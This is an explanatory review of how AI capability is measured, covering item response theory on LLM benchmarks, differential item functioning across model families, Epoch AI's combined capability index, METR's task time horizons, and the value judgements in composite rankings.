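The 1,000 entries that Paquin and Jain analysed included only 869 distinct models, which came from 50 combinations of base family and size. Their two groups of 500 therefore contained many closely related models, so the correlation of 0.992 shows that the question difficulties are stable for models of these kinds. Different questions might be hard for a new family of models.

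Fine-tuned copies of a base model can give very similar answers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.90 in one case where fine-tuning changed the model little. Part of any such correlation arises because the same items are hard for all models, which IRT already accounts for. But suppose the copies' answers to an item still had a correlation of 0.5 after we accounted for ability and difficulty. Then *n* copies would provide as much information about the item's difficulty as *n*/(1 + 0.5(*n* − 1)) independent models, so 20 copies would be equivalent to only about 1.9.

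Models from different families also make similar mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of 15 models on rough estimation problems. The average errors of two models on the same items correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Similar training text or the questions themselves could explain this. An IRT model would attribute most of the shared error to item difficulty. That is harmless for ranking these models, but the difficulty estimates might not hold for a model trained on different text.

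The items are not independent either. MMLU's 14,042 questions are grouped into 57 subjects, and Paquin and Jain estimate that the effective number of independent observations is closer to 57 than to 14,042. When they allowed for this grouping in their study of question wording, the typical standard error rose by a factor of 1.65. Even after accounting for every factor in their models, Hardy and colleagues also found that some items on the Open LLM Leaderboard were still related.

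Marginal maximum likelihood usually assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, but the models tested on a benchmark may form one cluster of small models and another of much larger ones, with nothing in between. An item whose difficulty lies in the gap will separate the clusters almost perfectly, so analysts can't tell from the answers where in the gap the difficulty lies or how steep the item's curve is. Estimating each ability as a separate unknown avoids assuming any distribution, but Paquin and Jain point out that the item estimates then don't settle on the right values, however many models take the test. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) describes a way to learn the shape of the distribution from the data, but its simulations used 2,000 test takers, far more than most benchmarks have.

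### Does an item work the same way for every model?

To compare two groups on the same scale, we need measurement invariance, which means that test takers of equal ability have the same chance of success on each item whichever group they belong to:

*P*(*x<sub>j</sub>* = 1 | θ, group) = *P*(*x<sub>j</sub>* = 1 | θ)

When an item breaks this rule, psychometricians say it shows differential item functioning. Under the rule, the groups can differ in average ability, as long as any difference on an item comes from the ability the test is meant to measure.

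In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for such items on five benchmarks, using models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families. They estimated how much easier or harder each item was for each family than its models' abilities would predict. They then kept the half of the items with the smallest differences, preserving the mix of subjects and difficulty, and used them to score models from developers whose models had not been used in the selection.

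The overall rankings hardly changed, with a Kendall's τ of 0.90 to 0.95 between the full benchmark and the selected half. Near-ties were much less stable. The table covers pairs of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other. It compares the selected items with random sets of the same length and mix.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, selected items | Pairs reversed, random items |
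|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of two nearly tied models is little better than a coin toss once the items that favour particular model families are removed. Differences between families explain only part of this, because on the first four benchmarks near-ties within a family also reversed about 10 percentage points more often than when random items were removed. Near-ties between families reversed more often still, by a further 7 to 18 percentage points. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks. An item that favours one family may still be fair, since that family may have a real skill that the estimated abilities missed. Zheng and Yang therefore ask for evidence that a lead of less than one point holds when the items change,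 which seems reasonable.

This problem is harder when comparing AI models with people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test designed for people needs new validation before anyone uses it on language models, and give personality questionnaires as an example. These often include pairs of opposite statements, with one scored in reverse. A model that gives the same answer to every statement therefore scores near the middle of the scale, as the average person does, but its score reflects a habit of answering rather than a personality.

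Exam questions may transfer better because they have right answers, but they don't transfer perfectly. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) describes work in which ten language models systematically underestimated item difficulty on a 1,031-item national exam in Brazil. Language models can preserve much of the order of difficulty that people experience, though how much varies widely between subjects and tests. An item's difficulty for people is therefore a useful first guess at its difficulty for AI models, but a poor basis for locating a model on a human scale.

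### When many results are missing

Despite these problems, the case for IRT is strongest when models have taken different items, which leaves gaps in the table of results. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) simulated four such comparisons, each with 8 to 12 systems, and used rank correlations to measure how well two methods recovered the true ranking.

| Simulated comparison | Results available | Plain average | Two-parameter IRT |
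|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drugs in clinical trials | 65% | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Driverless cars | 60% | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In another 150 conditions, which varied the amount of missing data and the range of difficulty, the average correlation for IRT never fell below 0.993.

Kang's simulation gave IRT much more favorable conditions, which may explain why its result seems to contradict that of Jiang and colleagues. Kang generated the data from the two-parameter model and then ranked the systems with the same model, so none of its assumptions could fail. Kang also arranged the gaps in the data to make a simple average misleading. For example, one weak cybersecurity product faced only easy attacks, while the best one faced mostly hard ones. Each system made between 200 and 1,000 attempts at each task, whereas a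 benchmark often records one. With six or eight tasks and hundreds of attempts at each, the item properties were easy to estimate even from a few systems.

The simulation shows that plain averages can be badly misleading when models are scored on different items, and that adjusting for difficulty can fix this. When no results were missing, averaging did as well as IRT. Kang compared IRT only with plain averaging, so the simulation doesn't show that the adjustment has to include discriminations. A Rasch model, which adjusts only for difficulty, might have done as well. Kang cautions that real evaluations may not follow the two-parameter model.

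IRT also needs some overlap to connect the scales. In Kang's simulations, every system took at least two tasks and every task had results from at least three systems. Real comparisons may need much more overlap. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines two versions of a test from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Only seven systems had results on both versions. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a trend line that joined the two would be distorted. Costa estimates that seven systems are enough to reliably detect a mismatch of about 25%, and that detecting a 10% mismatch would take about 31.

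### Getting more data

Some researchers try to get more information from each answer. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the probability a model assigns to its answers as well as whether they are right. A probability of 0.99 on the correct option is stronger evidence of ability than 0.55, though both are recorded as 1 in the response matrix. The method assumes that these probabilities follow the same curve as the right and wrong answers, which might not hold for a badly calibrated model.

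Others predict an item's difficulty from its content, so that the estimate doesn't depend only on a few models' answers. In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for reading questions used in American schools, but say the approach remains untested for tasks such as open-ended writing and reasoning over many steps. It may also work poorly on mixed benchmarks such as MMLU, where a language model's predictions explained only 13% of the variation in difficulty, a correlation of about 0.36.

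The most direct remedy is to pool the responses that evaluators already collect. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that anyone who publishes a benchmark result should also release the items, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score for each response. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

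These totals come to about 67 responses per item, and the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. Many of the datasets are therefore still small by the standards of human testing, and the paper lists limited samples of models among the unsolved problems. Pooling old results also can't help with the hardest items. Bulut analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, and 27 of the 500 tasks were not solved in any of them. Finding out which of those 27 is hardest requires results from stronger models, and there are never many of those.

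Releasing the items also risks contamination, because developers can train on them. The paper describes this risk and the work of coordinating releases as manageable, and proposes shared records of how items have been used and whether they have leaked. Commercial publishers with private tests may disagree, but they could release the table of right and wrong answers immediately and the questions once they retire the test.

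Item-level data can also help detect contamination. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same paper, describes how organisations that test people try out new items on a representative sample before using them, then watch for changes in the items' statistics. If an item suddenly becomes easier while similar ones don't, it may have leaked. AI evaluators could do the same if they kept results from enough models before and after the change.

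### More abilities, less certainty

All of these problems get worse when analysts replace a single ability with a profile of several abilities. Each extra ability adds another discrimination to estimate for every item. For the benchmark with 50 models and 5,000 items, going from one ability to three doubles the number of item properties from 10,000 to 20,000, leaving about 12 answers to estimate each one.

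The models' scores become less certain too. In the earlier example, 100 well-matched items measured one ability with a standard error of 0.20. With 20 items for each of five abilities, the standard error would be 0.45 for each ability and 0.63 for the difference between any two. A gap of one unit between a model's reasoning and its knowledge could easily be due to chance.

Assuming a single ability is not always safer, because the extra dimensions may be real. Zheng and Yang had data from thousands of models, and their procedure for predicting hidden answers selected 8 dimensions for WinoGrande and 128 for BIG-Bench Hard. They needed these dimensions to compare model families fairly, but did not interpret them as abilities. A description can therefore predict answers well and still have too many dimensions for anyone to name them or measure each one separately for a new model.

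Analysts can reduce the number of parameters to estimate by deciding in advance which ability each item requires. When Paquin and Jain split MMLU into STEM and other subjects, each item still had only one discrimination parameter, and the second ability added little more than a correlation between the two abilities. However, this kind of analysis can only measure abilities that someone has already thought of.

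## What is a single score still good for?

A profile needs results on every ability it covers, but most AI models have taken only a few of the available benchmarks. Benchmarks also go out of date. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Newer benchmarks can be too hard to distinguish between older models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To compare models across many years, researchers have to join several benchmarks into one scale.

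Some decisions also require a single ranking. A hospital that buys one system, or a regulator that applies stricter rules above some threshold, has to weigh strengths against weaknesses. If a publisher reports only separate scores, readers will combine them privately, and nobody can check how. Publishing a formula for combining the scores lets others see and criticize the trade-offs.

A single number is also easier to use in public debate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a chart of how long a task the best systems can complete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. Outsiders can also use an index to hold a company to account. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI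 was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* the finding that Anthropic's progress on Epoch AI's index, whose code is public, had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

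Researchers also need a clear target to tell whether a change helped overall. Ho and colleagues used their scale to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Their central estimate was a sixfold reduction each year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold.

### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's index uses the method that Ho and colleagues describe. It treats each benchmark much as item response theory treats an item. The predicted score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

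score = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C<sub>m</sub>* − *D<sub>b</sub>*))

where *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty and α<sub>*b*</sub> is its slope, the equivalent of an item's discrimination.

When the same models are tested on two benchmarks, their scores connect the benchmarks' scales. In the invented example below, the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

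| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Second | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| Third | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Newest | not tested | 50% | 3 |

The easy benchmark gives the second and third models capabilities of 1 and 2. Their log-odds on the hard benchmark are about −2 and −1, so its slope is also 1 and a model would need a capability of 3 to score 50%. The newest model scores 50%, so its capability is 3, which is three units above the oldest model's, although the two have no test in common. If only one model had taken both benchmarks, we could not have separated the hard benchmark's difficulty from its slope.

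Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer results. They then used software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On the paper's scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. With those values, one unit equals about 24 index points, and GPT-4, at 1.60, would get 125.

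The combined scale predicts some results that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to METR's time horizons on about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. Six of those benchmarks did better than the combined scale, but each had at most 13 models in common with METR's data, so those results are less reliable.

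The researchers acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its questions, because the method counts each half as a separate benchmark. Suppose a model's mathematics score implies a capability of 150 and its coding score implies 140. Weighted equally, they give a combined estimate of about 145. Splitting the mathematics test raises the estimate to about 147, even though the model has answered no new questions. Fitting the formula to individual questions would avoid this, but many benchmarks publish only averages. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, so a subject with many separate tests can have a large influence even if nobody intended it.

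### A score measured in hours

A point on Epoch's index has no meaning outside the index. METR's time horizon is also a single score, but it uses a familiar unit, time. It is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages their successful times, using a geometric mean. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and analysts fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

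log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty.

METR's original tasks had an average β of about 0.6. An AI system with a time horizon of two hours would then have these chances of success:

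| Time a person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

A model with a two-hour time horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. Its chance of success also isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

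*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold each year.

Epoch's index had implied something similar a year earlier. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units of capability a year and that each unit multiplied the time horizon by about 40. Extending GPT-5's August 2025 horizon at this rate gives about 30 hours by November 2026, with a range of 19 to 53 hours from the 95% interval for the rate. The test is imperfect because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but it is good evidence that one number can support a useful forecast.

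The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026, METR's older tasks were nearly too easy for it. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Plausible errors in those times changed the horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but changed doubling times by less than 10%. This is expected because an error that doubles every task's length also doubles every horizon, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder ones.

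Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from other organisations' benchmarks. In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, competition mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

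A time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are reliably harder for AI. METR considered the measure unsuitable for questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Because a video's length has little to do with how hard the questions are, extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes.

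### Are the intervals real?

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This would make it an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Models can be ranked without equal intervals, but claiming that progress has sped up requires them.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals between scores. In Epoch's index, the logistic formula sets the intervals, so a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the scores about equally well. With that line, the second rise would count about two-thirds as much as the first.

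Even the logistic formula leaves a choice. If we define *A* = exp(*C*) and *B* = exp(*D*), then

σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = *A*<sup>α</sup> / (*A*<sup>α</sup> + *B*<sup>α</sup>)

Both sides give the same prediction for every score. But if *C* rises by the same amount each year, *A* is multiplied by the same factor, so one analyst could report steady progress and another exponential progress from the same data. Epoch's index and METR's time horizon have roughly this relationship, which is why the index looks like a straight line on a chart while the time horizon curves sharply upwards.

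Taking either scale literally can lead to odd conclusions. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, with 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from one to the other would exceed all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it is only 1.3 doublings. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is about twice as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the later improvement less impressive.

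The psychologist Joel Michell has raised this problem for psychometrics as a whole. He objects that psychometricians assume traits such as ability are quantities, an assumption they ought to test. We can show that length is a quantity by laying two equal rods end to end and checking that they match a rod twice as long. We can't join two people's reasoning abilities in this way. People's abilities may only have an order, in which case there is no fact about whether one gap between them is twice as large as another.

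One reply is that the formula makes predictions that could turn out to be false. If *L* is the log-odds of a model's score, then for any three models on one benchmark

(*L*<sub>1</sub> − *L*<sub>2</sub>) / (*L*<sub>2</sub> − *L*<sub>3</sub>) = (*C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>2</sub>) / (*C*<sub>2</sub> − *C*<sub>3</sub>)

because the benchmark's difficulty and slope cancel out. The ratio of the two gaps should therefore be the same on every benchmark, apart from chance. Three models that score 88%, 73% and 50% on one test have a ratio of 1. If they score 50%, 27% and 12% on a harder test, the ratio is again 1, and the intervals are consistent. If the middle model scores 40% instead, the ratio falls to about 0.26, which would be evidence against a common interval scale.

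This reply answers part of Michell's objection by turning an assumption into something analysts can check. But the version of the formula with *A* and *B* would pass the same test, so analysts still couldn't tell from the data whether progress is steady or exponential. Lewis adds that even a perfect result would establish intervals only for success on benchmark questions, and equal steps in answering mathematics questions need not reflect equal steps in mathematical ability.

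Nguyen and Fithian found a similar problem within METR's data. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems, then compared those estimates with the time people needed. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except that it hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing the relationship between time and difficulty alongside the horizons, so readers can see where equal steps on the chart represent different increases in difficulty.

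Physicists once had similar trouble measuring temperature, because mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly between their fixed points. They solved it by improving their theories and instruments together over a long period. Lewis mentions this as a hopeful precedent but doubts it will be easy to follow, because AI measures differ far more than thermometers did and have few fixed points outside the tests themselves.

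### Combining benchmarks is a kind of vote

The weights in a composite index set how much a gain in one skill offsets a loss in another. Whether users should accept those weights depends on what the users value, so it can't be settled by collecting more data. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement about how much each skill matters.

It might seem fairer to ignore the scores and let each benchmark vote with its ranking. But three benchmarks can disagree in a way that leaves no winner:

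| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Mathematics | B | C | A |
| Office work | C | A | B |

Model A beats B on two of the three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so each model loses to another on most of the benchmarks.

Averaging the ranks always produces an order, but the order of two models can depend on whether a third is included. Suppose three benchmarks rank three models in the order A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The average rank is 1.8 for A and 1.6 for B, so B comes first. If C's developer withdraws it, A's average becomes 1.4 and B's stays at 1.6. A now comes first, although neither model's answers have changed.

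In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some such fault. For three or more models, we might want a method that meets these conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings and always produces a consistent order.
- If every benchmark puts A above B, so does the combined ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the benchmarks rank those two models.

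Arrow showed that the only methods that meet all of the conditions copy the ranking of one benchmark and ignore the rest. A leaderboard that combines rankings must therefore violate at least one condition, usually the last.

A weighted average of scores avoids Arrow's result because it uses the size of each gap as well as the order. With fixed weights, adding a third model can't change the order of A and B. But this works only if we can say how many points on one benchmark are worth a point on another. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that without such comparisons Arrow's result still applies, even if we know the sizes of the gaps within each benchmark. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a composite index, but it shows that the publisher can't avoid a value judgement by switching to rankings.

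Epoch's index gets its weights from a statistical fit, but it still has the problem. Epoch AI notes that new results can slightly shift the values of models whose own scores haven't changed. Results for a third model could therefore reverse the order of two others that were nearly tied.

### One number or several?

Scoring several abilities separately has so far offered little advantage over a single score for ranking models. A plain average ranked models slightly better than BenchMIRT, which used two abilities, and total scores can put groups of models in the right order even when items are unequal. Separate scores are more useful for checking a ranking. A publisher could recalculate the ranking with several reasonable sets of weights and report the highest and lowest place each model reaches, so that buyers could see whether a model's lead depended on the publisher's choice of weights.

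A single scale can track a long trend that no individual benchmark covers, but it is less reliable for detecting changes in the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that progress by the best models almost doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Lewis suggests that the 2024 change may come partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared around then, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and they separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the newer tests favoured the skills that developers were improving, scores on the scale would rise faster even if general capability did not. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the formula is supposed to account for differences in how sharply benchmarks separate models.

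Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress on several measures separately and found it on three, all mainly about programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

How well a single score predicts performance on new work depends mainly on how closely that work resembles the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted scores on Epoch's index into METR time horizons and compared them with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading, while most jobs depend on context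 and other people. The forecast of about 30 hours therefore predicted METR's next result well but would have been a poor guide to what a company could delegate.

Adding more scores helps only if some of them cover work that the existing scores leave out. In METR's November tests, the models also had to design new evaluations for AI systems. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A single test of research judgement might have predicted that failure, but more scores for coding and mathematics would not have.

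A single score can show where a model's results need explaining, though it explains little by itself. Ho and colleagues used each model's overall capability to predict its score on every benchmark, then looked for large errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Since the predictions account for overall capability, these errors point to differences in what the companies' models are good at. The researchers consider them weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated more on code and Google more on images. Confirming this would require knowing how the companies trained their models.
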